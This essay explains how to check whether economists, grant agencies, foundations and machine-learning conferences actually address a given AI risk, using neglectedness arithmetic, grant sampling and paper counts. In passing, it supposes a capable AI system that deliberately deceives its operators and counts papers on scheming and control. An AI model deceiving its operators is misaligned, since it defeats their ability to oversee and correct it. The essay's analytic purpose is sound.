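# How to check whether other fields cover an AI risk before giving it lower priority

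## What it means to say that another field has a risk covered

AI safety is the community of researchers, funders and policy staff who try to prevent large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. They cannot work on every risk, so they rank them. They often rank a risk lower because another field already seems to be dealing with it, as economists do with unemployment and arms-control bodies do with autonomous weapons. A coverage claim is the claim that a risk needs no extra effort from AI safety because an adjacent field is already handling it adequately. An adjacent field is a research or policy community that works on related problems but is not part of AI safety. Testing a coverage claim takes longer than making one, because it combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

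In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained why the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, would make AI a priority. He tentatively ranked AI misuse and accidents above job losses and inequality from automation, because the economic harm would probably arrive gradually, was less likely to amount to a global catastrophe, and was "somewhat less neglected". The last reason is a mild claim that another field has the risk covered. Shortening it to "economists will deal with AI and labour" would make it a stronger claim.

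The claim that economists have a risk covered justifies leaving it alone only if they know about the risk and spend time and money on it. The risk they study must also be the one that worried the funder, not a milder one with the same name. Finally, their work must make the harm less likely or less severe.

Economists clearly know about AI's transformation of the economy. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement on it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). But the signatories asked for research and institutions that they thought were still missing. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, said that AI capabilities were "advancing far faster than our understanding of the economic implications".

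Economists have since put some time and money into the subject. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists, held a conference on it in September 2025, which produced sixteen papers. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that authors were to assume that AI at or beyond the level of the brightest human minds exists, and work out what follows for their own area. The organisers also told them that economists needed to "radically increase" their attention to AI, which suggests that the profession did not already have enough people working on it.

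It is less clear whether economists study the same version of the risk. In that volume, Manning and Aguirre find 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Restrepo models an economy in which labour's share of income approaches zero. Both papers would count as work on "AI and jobs", but they concern very different futures. When Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts on policy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, which help most when there are other jobs to train for. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles worries instead that people who no longer do the work may lose their hold over the economy and the state, a process known as gradual disempowerment. jesswhittles acknowledges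 that there is plenty of general talk about AI and jobs, but writes that this route from job loss to powerlessness "seems highly neglected". Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, goes further and treats the two as basically one issue. On that definition, a field that studies only moderate unemployment has covered a small part of the risk.

The NBER volume offers policy frameworks for reducing the harm, but the bureau's rules bar it from making recommendations, so someone else has to make them. Basic measurements are also disputed. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, of five ways to measure how exposed a job is to AI. The results differ most for the jobs that people most want to flag, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. A government that wanted to target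 help based on exposure would first have to choose a measure.

### From attention to reduced risk

Aid agencies have a similar difficulty when they report what their money achieved. OECD's *Managing for sustainable development results* addresses this with a results chain, which runs from inputs such as money and staff, through activities and outputs, to outcomes and impact. Each stage is supposed to contribute to the next, so the links matter as much as the results. A claim that another field covers a risk involves a similar chain, which runs from attention (any sign that people in the field have noticed the risk) to a reduction in the risk.

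| Step | Evidence that bears on it | How the chain can break here |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Speeches, open statements, a mention in a paper, a clause in a preamble | Nobody gets time or money to follow it up |
| Resources | Grants, budgets, posts, working hours | The money goes to a different version of the risk |
| Outputs | Papers, datasets, tools, draft rules | Nobody with the power to act can apply them |
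| Use | Laws, standards and company practices, with a record of the work that shaped them | The measure is weak, or nobody enforces it |
| Reduced risk | Fewer or smaller harms; for harms that have not happened yet, a mechanism that holds up under testing | The harm moves to places that the measure does not reach |

Evidence at the top of the table is the easiest to gather. Anyone can count papers in an afternoon, while tracing one law back to the research behind it may take weeks, so most coverage claims rest on evidence of attention and resources. This evidence is poor for confirming a claim but good for refuting one, since a field in which nobody has noticed a risk is unlikely to be reducing it, except by accident.

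Use needs particular care because research can be used in different ways. *Knowledge in process*, a study of how epidemiology reaches local health policy, describes two ways to grade use. Knott and Wildavsky's "ladder" of 1980 has seven stages, with implementation and impact at the top, and higher stages count as better. The other scheme distinguishes instrumental use, where research shapes a particular decision; conceptual use, where it changes how officials think; and symbolic use, where officials cite it to support a position they already hold. Symbolic use does not fit on the ladder. When a ministry cites labour economists to defend a decision it has already made, the citation does nothing to address the risk.

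### Neglectedness and the next dollar

Coverage matters to a priority because of neglectedness, which is how little effort a problem receives relative to its size. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses it as one of three factors in a widely used method for comparing problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one more unit of resources would do into a product:

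good done per extra unit = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra unit)

These factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is 1/R times a constant, where R is the effort the problem already receives, because a million dollars is a much larger percentage increase for a small field than for a large one. The usual reason for caring about R is diminishing returns, since people take the best opportunities first and leave worse ones for latecomers.

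Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed a more exact rule. In an area with many separate and dissimilar problems, benefits B grow roughly with the logarithm of resources R, so that B = k log R + c, where k and c are constants. One more unit of resources is then worth about k/R. If resources grow exponentially, the rule predicts linear progress. American drug approvals fit this prediction, since their number rose roughly linearly while research spending rose exponentially. Cotton-Barratt grants that other causes may have contributed to the drug trend, and offers the rule as a first approximation.

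In a coverage claim, R must count only effective effort, meaning work that lowers the probability or harm of the risk in question. Suppose an analyst adds up the grants in an adjacent field and gets $100 million, of which only $5 million pays for effective work. The analyst estimates the value of the next dollar at k/100 million, but it is actually k/5 million, which is twenty times higher. The error is slightly smaller for larger sums, because the new money itself uses up good opportunities. The next $1 million is worth about 18 times the analyst's estimate. On the 80,000 Hours scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, the twentyfold error lowers the problem's score by 2.6 points.

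The twentyfold figure assumes that the new dollar is spent entirely on work aimed at the risk. If the funder gives it to the same field on the same terms, only five cents of it are effective, and the gain is 0.05k/5 million, which is k/100 million again. The analyst's estimate then happens to be correct. The gap measures the value of aimed work, so a funder who responds to it with another general grant to the field will not gain that value.

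The main difficulty is deciding how much of the $100 million to count. 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, which is aimed at the problem, from indirect effort, which is aimed at something else but also helps with the problem. In its example, few scientists work on preventing the causes of ageing, but most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research as a whole, which is enormous. Indirect effort can therefore be the larger part, as Gavin Leech has argued for academic research and AI safety.

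One way to count indirect work is to apply a relevance discount, the fraction taken off its value when comparing it with work aimed directly at the risk. Suppose the $100 million consists of $2 million of direct work and $98 million of indirect work. A 97% discount on the indirect work leaves a total of about $5 million, so counting the full $100 million overstates the effort twentyfold. A 90% discount leaves $11.8 million, and the overstatement falls to about eight and a half times. Few people could say with confidence which discount is right, and the choice changes the total by more than a factor of two.

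The other way, which 80,000 Hours usually follows, is to count only direct effort in R and lower the problem's solvability score, because the people working on it indirectly will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Either method works if the analyst uses it consistently, but including indirect effort in R and also lowering the solvability score counts the same work against the problem twice.

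### Where the arithmetic fails

Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be logarithmic in the middle of a field's life, but not at the very start, where they may be higher, or at the end, where they may be lower. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and with its square root in young ones. If progress follows the same curve, which is a guess, the value of the next dollar in a young field is inversely proportional to the square root of R, and the twentyfold error shrinks to a factor of about 4.5.

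*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the whole method because work on some problems has no benefit until the last piece is in place. For example, a bill that is three votes short fails just as surely as one that is thirty short. If a risk has this kind of threshold, the next dollar may do the most good in an adjacent field that has done 90% of the work, and the least in one that has done 5%. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that very small fields can also have increasing returns, because early workers learn the subject, divide the labour and make it easier for others to join. 80,000 Hours doubts that this happens often above a very small scale. Still, a funder who finds that almost nobody is working on a risk should ask whether a single grant can achieve anything, or whether the work needs a group of several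 people to begin.

Another objection is that the gap may exist for a good reason. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another Forum essay, imagines a world in which all donors share the same values, know the same facts and give where the next dollar does most good. They would move money until every funded cause offered the same return, and only causes that deserved no money would go unfunded. Real donors are less well informed, but when informed people leave a problem alone, it may be because they know that working on it would do little good. A gap is more promising when the reason for it is unrelated to the value of the work, such as when a field cares less about future generations than the funder does.

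### Two errors, and when a check is worth making

A funder can wrongly believe that another field covers a risk, or fail to notice that one does. The first mistake means that nobody reduces the risk, and the funder misses the unusually good returns that early work aimed at it would have brought. The second leads to duplicated work, money that earns k/100 million when the funder expects k/5 million, and newcomers who repeat mistakes that specialists made decades ago.

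A mistaken belief that a risk is covered probably lasts longer than a mistaken belief that it is neglected, although the two errors are symmetrical in the arithmetic. Newcomers who enter a crowded field soon meet the people already working in it. A funder who stays out because the risk is said to be covered doesn't get that kind of correction, and has been given a reason not to look. This is a reason to check claims that a risk is covered more carefully than claims that it is neglected.

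Not every claim that another field covers a risk needs checking. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health modellers, explains that information has value only if it changes the decision. The most a study can be worth is the expected value of perfect information, which is the average result of choosing after learning the truth minus the average result of the best choice available now.

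Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $1 million to spend. If economists have the risk covered, a dollar spent on it buys 0.2 units of good; if they do not, it buys 4. The best alternative buys 1.5. The funder thinks there is a 70% chance that economists have the risk covered, so a dollar spent on it buys 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.34 units on average, which is less than the alternative. With a perfect check, the funder would choose the alternative in the 70% of cases where the risk is covered and fund work on the risk in the other 30%, for an average of 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.25. The funder could spend a third of the budget on that check and still break even. A funder who was 98% sure that the risk was covered could still spend about 3%. But if the alternative bought 5 units per dollar, the check would be worth nothing, because no result would change the choice. The same reasoning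 can be applied to Karnofsky's ranking. If gradual onset and smaller stakes were enough to put automation lower, then whether economists had it covered made no difference.

### Writing a claim that evidence can refute

"Economists are working on AI and labour" cannot fail, since a single working paper makes it true. A claim that can fail names the risk, the scenario, the field, the period and the result that would refute it. For instance:

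> Between 2024 and 2026, labour and public-finance economists covered the risk that AI takes over most paid work within ten years and leaves most people without income or political influence. They produced at least five detailed proposals for that scenario, and at least one government began implementing one of them. The claim is false if a reviewer finds fewer than five such proposals, or finds no government that began implementing one.

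The thresholds are matters of judgement, and another reviewer might ask for ten proposals or accept a pilot scheme. Setting them before searching matters more than their exact values, because otherwise reviewers will judge whatever they find by whether they already expected the risk to be covered.

The scope of the risk also needs to be defined early. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, so a motivated person can raise or lower a problem's priority by redefining it, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Claims about how well labour risks are covered are prone to this mismatch, because they can measure the stakes of mass disempowerment but count everything written about automation as effort to address it. The essay *How can economists have an impact* suggests that researchers ask themselves "Which risk is my research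 addressing and how?" A reviewer can ask the same question about each piece of research they count, and drop those for which there is no answer.

The period a claim covers matters because the effort going into a risk changes over time. The signatories of July 2026 may bring new money and people, so a claim that fails for 2024 to 2026 could hold two years later. A claim can also be partly right. If economists have good plans for 7.2 million clerical and administrative workers but none for a world without paid work, the reviewer should split the claim and let the AI safety field give lower priority only to the part that passed.

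## Following the money in adjacent fields

Funding records are a natural place to start checking whether another field covers a risk, since a field usually has to pay people to work on the risks it handles. Public funders often publish each grant's title, abstract, amount and start date. They seldom record which risk a grant addresses, so an analyst has to read the abstracts to find out what a field spends on a risk.

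### Estimating spending from a sample

Reading every abstract takes a long time, so analysts often read a sample. They begin with a broad search of the funder's database. The search needs high recall, which means that it finds most of the relevant grants, even at the cost of low precision, which means that many of the grants it finds are irrelevant. The analyst can discard irrelevant grants later but will never see a grant that the search missed. The analyst then draws a random sample, reads each abstract, and writes down the grant's primary aim and any secondary aims. The last step is to scale up:

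spending on the risk ≈ money in all grants found × (money in sampled grants aimed at the risk ÷ money in all sampled grants)

Suppose a search finds 1,000 grants worth $400 million. The analyst reads 100 of them, worth $38 million, and finds four aimed at the risk, worth $1.9 million. That is 5% of the money in the sample, so the analyst estimates that $20 million of the $400 million is aimed at the risk. Counting grants instead of dollars would have given a lower estimate, 4% or $16 million, because the four grants were larger than average.

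The search terms need to come from the adjacent field. An economist with a grant to study how wages change when machines do most of the work may write about "automation" or "the labour share" and never mention machine learning. A search for AI terms would miss that grant, and the reviewer would underestimate how much economists spend on the risk.

Sorting grants works best with a list written beforehand. *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, an OECD working paper, used a list of key terms to find AI projects in 13 funding databases from eight countries and the European Union. This kind of search can show how much governments spend on AI, but not which risks the money addresses. In *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19*, OECD researchers sorted pandemic grants by the research priorities the World Health Organization had set. A reviewer could do the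 same with a list of AI risks to see which risks had received no money.

### One agency, three answers

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* applies the sampling method to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research. The Federation, a policy research group, wanted to know how much of NSF's AI money went to "trustworthy AI" in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Its analysts searched the awards of the computing directorate, NSF's main funder of AI research, for nine terms, such as "machine learning", "NLP" and "reinforcement learning". They found about 1,000 grants a year, many of which had little to do with AI. They then read the abstracts of 100 randomly chosen grants from each year, or 500 out of about 5,000.

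The analysts gave every grant a primary research direction, and some a secondary or tertiary one. Interpretability, robustness/safety, fairness and privacy counted as trustworthy AI. The other categories were research that makes AI more capable, research that applies AI to other subjects, and grants that were not about AI. The analysts also published the sample with their classifications, so anyone who disagrees can reclassify the grants.

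The study contains three different answers to the question of how much NSF spends on trustworthy AI:

| What the analyst counts | Share of AI funding | Dollars a year, if NSF spends $800 million on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI | 2.5% | $20 million |
| Grants with trustworthy AI as their primary aim | 10–15% | $80–120 million |
| Grants with trustworthy AI as any of their aims | about 18% | about $144 million |

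The $800 million is an approximate figure for all of NSF, but the shares by aim come only from its computing directorate. The larger dollar figures are therefore based on the assumption that the rest of NSF divides its AI money the same way. The computing directorate had 54% of NSF's AI money in fiscal year 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's 2026 budget request, so those figures would be roughly half as large if the rest of NSF funded no trustworthy AI.

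Computer science funding for the problem ranges from $20 million to $144 million depending on which grants are counted, so an analyst could use the low figure to argue that the problem is neglected or the high one to argue that it is covered. If the value of the next dollar is k/R, the choice changes that value sevenfold. The count by primary aim is the best measure of direct effort. Counting only dedicated programmes misses relevant grants from general programmes, while counting grants with any relevant aim credits the whole of a grant to what may be a side interest. Grants with a secondary interest in trustworthy AI are indirect effort, and an analyst who includes them should apply a relevance discount.

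### How much a small sample can show

Robustness/safety was usually the largest of the four directions, at about 6% of the directorate's AI money. The standard error for a share p in a random sample of n grants is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.4 percentage points when p = 0.06 and n = 100. The 95% range for a single year is therefore roughly 1% to 11%. Pooling all 500 abstracts narrows it to between 4% and 8%.

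Those ranges are too narrow because they hold only if all 100 abstracts describe AI grants of equal size. Some of the abstracts were not about AI, which leaves fewer to estimate from. A few large grants can also account for most of the money. If the standard deviation of grant sizes equals their mean, 100 grants carry about as much information as 50 grants of equal size.

Small samples are even worse at showing trends. The Federation of American Scientists found no clear trend in robustness funding, but even a doubling from 6% to 12% between two years would have been within sampling error. Privacy research's share rose from under 1% to over 6%, which is about the smallest change that samples of this size can detect. To estimate each year's robustness share to within two percentage points, an analyst would need to read about 540 AI grants a year. It helps to read all of the largest grants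 and sample only the rest.

Many AI risks are much narrower than robustness, and a sample may contain no grants on them. If a reviewer reads 500 AI grants and finds none aimed at a risk, the true share could still be about 0.6%, since a sample of that size would miss grants that rare about one time in twenty. Finding none is good evidence that the field spends little on the risk, but it doesn't show that the field spends nothing.

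The label matters as much as the sample size. In this study, "robustness/safety" mostly means ordinary reliability, such as whether a system keeps working when its data change or someone tampers with its inputs. The category also includes projects that identify risks and failure modes. The Federation gives the example of a method for supplying training data that helps an image-recognition model learn useful patterns instead of spurious ones. This research is worthwhile, but most of it would do little about a capable system that deliberately deceives its operators. Six per cent of $800 million is $48 million a year, and if only 10% of that counts as relevant, the total falls to $4.8 million.

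The analysts also had only titles and abstracts, which applicants write partly to please the funder. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* reports that 34% of NSF awards contained diversity-related terms in 2022 and 9% in 2025, after a change of government. Some of that fall must reflect different research, but some researchers probably did similar work and described it differently. The number of grants that mention "safety" could also rise or fall because applicants change their wording.

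### NSF funding since 2022

The Federation's data end just before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for a programme closer to AI safety. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) names two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and gives two deadlines, the second in January 2024. NSF sought ways to monitor AI for unsafe behaviour and systems that are robust to extreme events. It announced $10.9 million for such projects and has since archived the programme.

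NSF's total AI spending seems to have grown, although it is hard to tell by how much. The agency's plan for fiscal year 2024 put $635.65 million into AI. The plan for 2025 put in $965.18 million, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). That is a 52% rise in a year when the agency's total appropriation fell slightly. NSF may have moved money into AI or applied the AI label to more of what it already funded, and its tables do not separate the two. *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), from AAU, an association of research universities, puts NSF's annual AI spending at $700 million.

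Budget requests are a poor guide to spending. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), and Congress gave it $8.75 billion. For 2027, the administration requested $655.23 million for AI at NSF, 32% less than in the 2025 plan. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, reports that the 2027 request repeats proposals that Congress had already rejected.

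The same documents help test the claim that economists already cover AI's effects on work. NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences had $12.42 million for AI in fiscal year 2024, or 2% of the agency's AI total. Only part of that can have gone to economists, and only part of their share to research on job loss. The 2027 request would cut the directorate's research budget from $150 million to zero. Economists have other sources of money, but NSF's AI total is not evidence that the agency pays them to study this risk.

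The budget documents aren't detailed enough to update the Federation's 10–15% figure. The 2027 request lists interpretability, control and robustness among the subjects that NSF will support, but doesn't give a separate amount for any of them, so someone would have to read a new sample of grants to get a current figure.

### Sorting every grant by machine

Language models can now sort every grant in a portfolio. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) uses them to classify 58,746 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded in 2025. About 9,300 of them (15.9%) were AI projects. Of these AI projects, 79% were in research and development, 14.7% involved clinical deployment or implementation, and only 5.7%, or about 530, dealt with health disparities. Those 530 projects are the place to start for anyone worried that medical AI will serve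 disadvantaged patients badly.

An earlier count gave a very different picture of NIH, with about 2% of its grants in AI. For *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) used Dimensions, a database in which the company Digital Science collects grant records from public sites and assigns them to fields of research. They found 235,692 competitive grants from 45 US agencies between 2017 and May 2023, of which 19,459 were in AI. AI research has grown since then, but the definitions probably differ too. One analysis could count a cancer study that uses machine learning to read scans as an AI project, while the other counts it as cancer research.

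Schoeberl and Dohmen checked 200 records in the Dimensions database by hand and judged it reliable enough for broad trends. They wrote that someone still needed to find out which AI topics the agencies were funding. Dimensions is useful for finding grants from several agencies at once, but its field labels are much too broad to support a claim that other fields cover a particular AI risk.

Classifying every grant removes sampling error but leaves classification error, which is most serious for rare subjects. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 grants address a risk. A model correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900, an error rate of 2%. Fewer than a third of the 288 flagged grants are relevant, and the analyst estimates a share of 2.9% when the true share is 1%. The analyst can correct the total for both kinds of mistake by reading a random sample of the flagged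 grants and another of the unflagged ones. Official figures may need the same check, because NSF also uses a language model to classify proposals by budget topic.

### Humanity AI: from the pledge to the grants

Foundations are harder to follow than public agencies because they often announce money long before they give it out. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation and nine other American foundations launched Humanity AI, which MacArthur described as a $500 million initiative over five years. It covers democracy, education, culture, labour and the economy, and security. Part of the money goes through a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages, and the foundations give the rest as "aligned" grants from their own programmes.

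In May 2026 the pool announced its first grants. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million, which add up to $8 million. The other $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) opened on September 10, with applications due on October 21. So in May the pool had awarded less than half of the headline sum, and 1.6% of the $500 million.

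A reviewer can estimate how much of the money relates to a particular risk by comparing the list with the previous section's example, in which AI takes over most paid work within ten years and leaves most people without income or political influence. The estimate depends on how broadly the reviewer defines what counts as related.

| What a grant must do to count | Grants that qualify | Sum | Share of the $18 million |
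|---|---|---|---|
| Name the loss of most paid work | None | $0 | 0% |
| Name labour or widely shared prosperity | AI Now Institute, TechEquity | $1 million | 6% |
| Name either of those, or the public's power to shape AI | The same two, DAIR Institute, AI Civics | $4.5 million | 25% |

The $1 million is the most reasonable figure, though it is still a little high. The AI Now Institute's grant covers AI's effects on labour, climate and government, so an even split would leave about $167,000 for labour and reduce the total to $667,000. Most of the $4.5 million is for AI Civics, a $3 million project that will begin with discussions in libraries about how communities can direct the use of AI. More public influence over AI might help people keep political power in an economy that no longer needs their work, but that is far from the project's stated purpose.

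One-line descriptions can also mislead. Ford describes the Council on Foreign Relations grant as paying for policy ideas on "consequential AI issues facing the U.S. and the world", which could include almost any risk. *Who Controls AI?*, by Siegel Family Endowment, another of the ten funders, groups the same grant with practical guidance for institutions adopting AI. A reviewer who had read only Ford's description might have counted the grant as coverage of the risk they were checking.

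The pool is only part of the initiative, so the aligned grants are worth checking too. The MacArthur Foundation has listed $10 million of its own, including $1 million for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth to support research on measuring AI's effect on the economy and workforce. Including these grants raises the total for the risk from $1 million to $2 million, and the total awarded from $8 million to $18 million. About 11% of the money on the two lists therefore relates to the risk, and none of the grant descriptions mentions a world without paid work.

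The open call may add more funding. Labour and the economy is one of its three subjects, so an equal split would give it about $3.3 million. However, Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes projects that are mainly research and do not advance community leadership and action. The call could pay for workers to organise around enforceable standards for AI at work, which may help them keep some bargaining power. It is less likely to pay for the detailed policy proposals that the example claim requires.

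### Accounting errors in funding totals

The easiest mistake is to count pledges as spending, because the pledge is usually the largest number in the announcement. A total for 2026 should include only the part of Humanity AI's $500 million that the foundations have awarded. The same applies to government budget requests. It is safest to record money pledged, awarded and paid out in separate columns, and to use only one of them when comparing funders.

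Regranted money often appears twice in funding records. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which NSF was to pass on to researchers. An analyst who adds this grant to NSF's awards under the programme could count up to $5 million twice. The same can happen with pooled funds, because a contribution may appear in the accounts of the foundation, the pool and the recipient. Counting only what final recipients receive avoids this problem.

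However, deleting every repeated name would also remove separate grants to the same organisation. Data & Society, the research institute that leads AI Civics, also appears on MacArthur's list with $500,000. NSF gave it another grant, to assess AI's environmental impact, under a responsible-technology programme that foundations helped to fund. These grants have different purposes, so the analyst should match purposes and dates as well as names, and keep all three grants if the question is about AI in general.

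Counting the full value of multi-year grants as annual spending can inflate the total several times over. NSF estimated that its average research grant in fiscal year 2025 would be worth $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000 in total, so adding up the full value of every active grant would overstate annual spending about threefold. Dimensions reports the whole award in the year a grant starts. That works reasonably well for a steady programme, but it makes spending appear to jump when a large grant begins and then vanish while researchers are still using the money.

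Another error is to credit a whole budget to one topic. NSF warns that its AI total may overlap with its totals for other topics, such as quantum science and biotechnology, so adding them together can count the same project more than once. Funding can also be correctly labeled as AI funding without being meant to reduce AI risk. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits to explore how AI could help with their work. The grants are unrestricted, but only the money that recipients choose to spend on reducing AI risk belongs in a total for that purpose. Auditors of climate aid have found similar problems with funders' labels.

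Unpublished grants, by contrast, make the total too low. US agencies differ in how they report grants, as Schoeberl and Dohmen point out, and private donors may publish late or not at all. Grant databases also leave out what companies pay their own staff to work on safety. A reviewer can ask the largest funders directly and compare their answers with maps that funders compile, such as the AI Safety Funder Bulletin. Even a complete list has limits, because agencies may know little about what grantees do with the money, according to *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI in American federal grants. A reviewer who finds no grants should name the databases and years searched, and ask people in the field about missing grants before concluding that nobody is paying for the work.

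## Counting publications

A reviewer can test whether another field covers a risk by counting its papers on that risk, though the count is only as reliable as the search used to find them. Papers are often easier to find than grants, and they are stronger evidence because they show what a field has produced, not only what was funded. They also include work that no grant database records, such as research that professors do on their ordinary salaries.

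Precision and recall matter here as they do for grants, and both can be calculated. If a search returns TP relevant papers and FP irrelevant ones, and misses FN relevant ones, then:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Low precision makes a risk look better covered than it is, because irrelevant papers inflate the count. Low recall makes it look more neglected than it is, because the search misses relevant papers. A funder should therefore worry most about precision before giving a risk lower priority, and about recall before calling it neglected.

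### Three ways to find papers

The most common method is to search titles and abstracts for a list of keywords. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, warn that these lists take a long time to build and go stale as a field's vocabulary changes. Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2022), in *Academic information retrieval using citation clusters*, reran the experts' keyword searches behind 25 systematic reviews in medicine and found that only 1% to 6% of the results were relevant. They could not tell how many relevant papers the searches missed, because they counted a paper as relevant only if the keyword search had found it.

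Keyword searches also capture little about how ideas relate to each other. One of the 25 searches combined surgery, bowel obstruction and cancer, but could not specify whether the surgery was for the obstruction or the cancer. Similarly, a search for "AI" and "pathogen" mixes papers about using AI to detect outbreaks with papers about AI helping someone cause one.

Citation clustering avoids some of these problems. An algorithm groups papers that cite each other, and the reviewer looks for groups that concern the risk. This can find papers that use unexpected words, but results varied widely when Bascur and colleagues tried it on networks of about seven million medical papers. For a review of retinoic acid as a treatment for a childhood cancer, the algorithm formed a cluster around a different drug for the same cancer and probably scattered the retinoic acid papers among other clusters. Papers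 on a narrow AI risk could likewise be scattered among clusters about language models, gene synthesis and arms control.

The results were also optimistic, because the simulated user already knew which papers were relevant when choosing a cluster. But when clusters and keywords returned about the same number of papers, only about a tenth appeared in both sets, so a reviewer who uses both methods will probably miss less.

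In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) combined clusters of papers with keywords and human reading. They started with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading titles and a sample of abstracts, they kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers. In the five clusters on robustness and interpretability, they estimated that 79% to 96% of the papers were relevant. They thought many relevant papers were probably in clusters they had left out. Their rule that at least half the papers must be about AI makes sense for computer science, but it would exclude a biosecurity cluster in which one paper in ten was about AI.

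The newest method is to screen every abstract with a language model. Aiken and colleagues had a model summarise each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary. Its precision was 88% and its recall 100% on papers about developing language models, compared with 86% and 73% on papers about chip design and manufacture. They ran the model only on papers from broad fields where they expected to find relevant work, which can exclude relevant papers before screening.

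| Method | Precision | Recall | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1–6% in 25 medical searches | Not measured | The field uses other words |
| Citation clusters | 79–96% in five AI safety clusters, after people had screened them | Unknown; very uneven in medicine | The papers do not cite each other |
| Language model reading abstracts | 86–88% on two technical topics | 73–100% | The definition is vague or the topic is rare |

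The rows describe different tasks, so the table is not a fair comparison. AI safety is also harder to define than chip design. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a classifier for it on 2,806 papers that its staff had labelled. According to ETO's *Documentation*, a second group of researchers independently labelled 256 of the papers, and the two groups agreed on only 75% of them. The classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. No classifier can be much more accurate than that when people disagree about how to label a quarter of the papers.

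These errors can have little effect on a total. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. If the classifier's measured error rates held across the whole literature, about 12,000 of those articles would be irrelevant, and the classifier would have missed about 8,000 relevant ones. The total would be only 9% too high, because the two kinds of error mostly cancel out. The errors would still matter to a reviewer who needs to know which papers exist, because the list would include the irrelevant articles and omit the missed ones.

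### Safety papers at three conferences

In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2%) under AI safety, defined as problems with frontier systems and misalignment. It classified papers on reliability and truthfulness separately, as it did papers on ethics and fairness.

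Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The largest proportional jump was between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. The 2026 figure excludes that year's NeurIPS, which took place too late for the count.

These shares are much higher than estimates for AI research as a whole. ETO puts safety at about 2% of AI research, even with a broader definition that includes bias. The eight clusters that Toner and Acharya found contain about 15,000 of 1.9 million papers, or less than 1%, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The three conferences publish only a small part of AI research, so their growth may not reflect trends elsewhere.

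The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 subdomains:

| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
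| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

The four largest subdomains contain 73% of the papers. Control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to, had just nine papers in eight years. A funder therefore can't infer from the hundredfold growth in safety research that work on every AI risk has grown.

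Counting each paper under only one subdomain can hide some of the work on a risk. A paper that tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen might be counted as a dangerous-capability evaluation instead of biorisk. Anyone checking biorisk should therefore read the 55 papers on dangerous capabilities as well as the three classified as biorisk.

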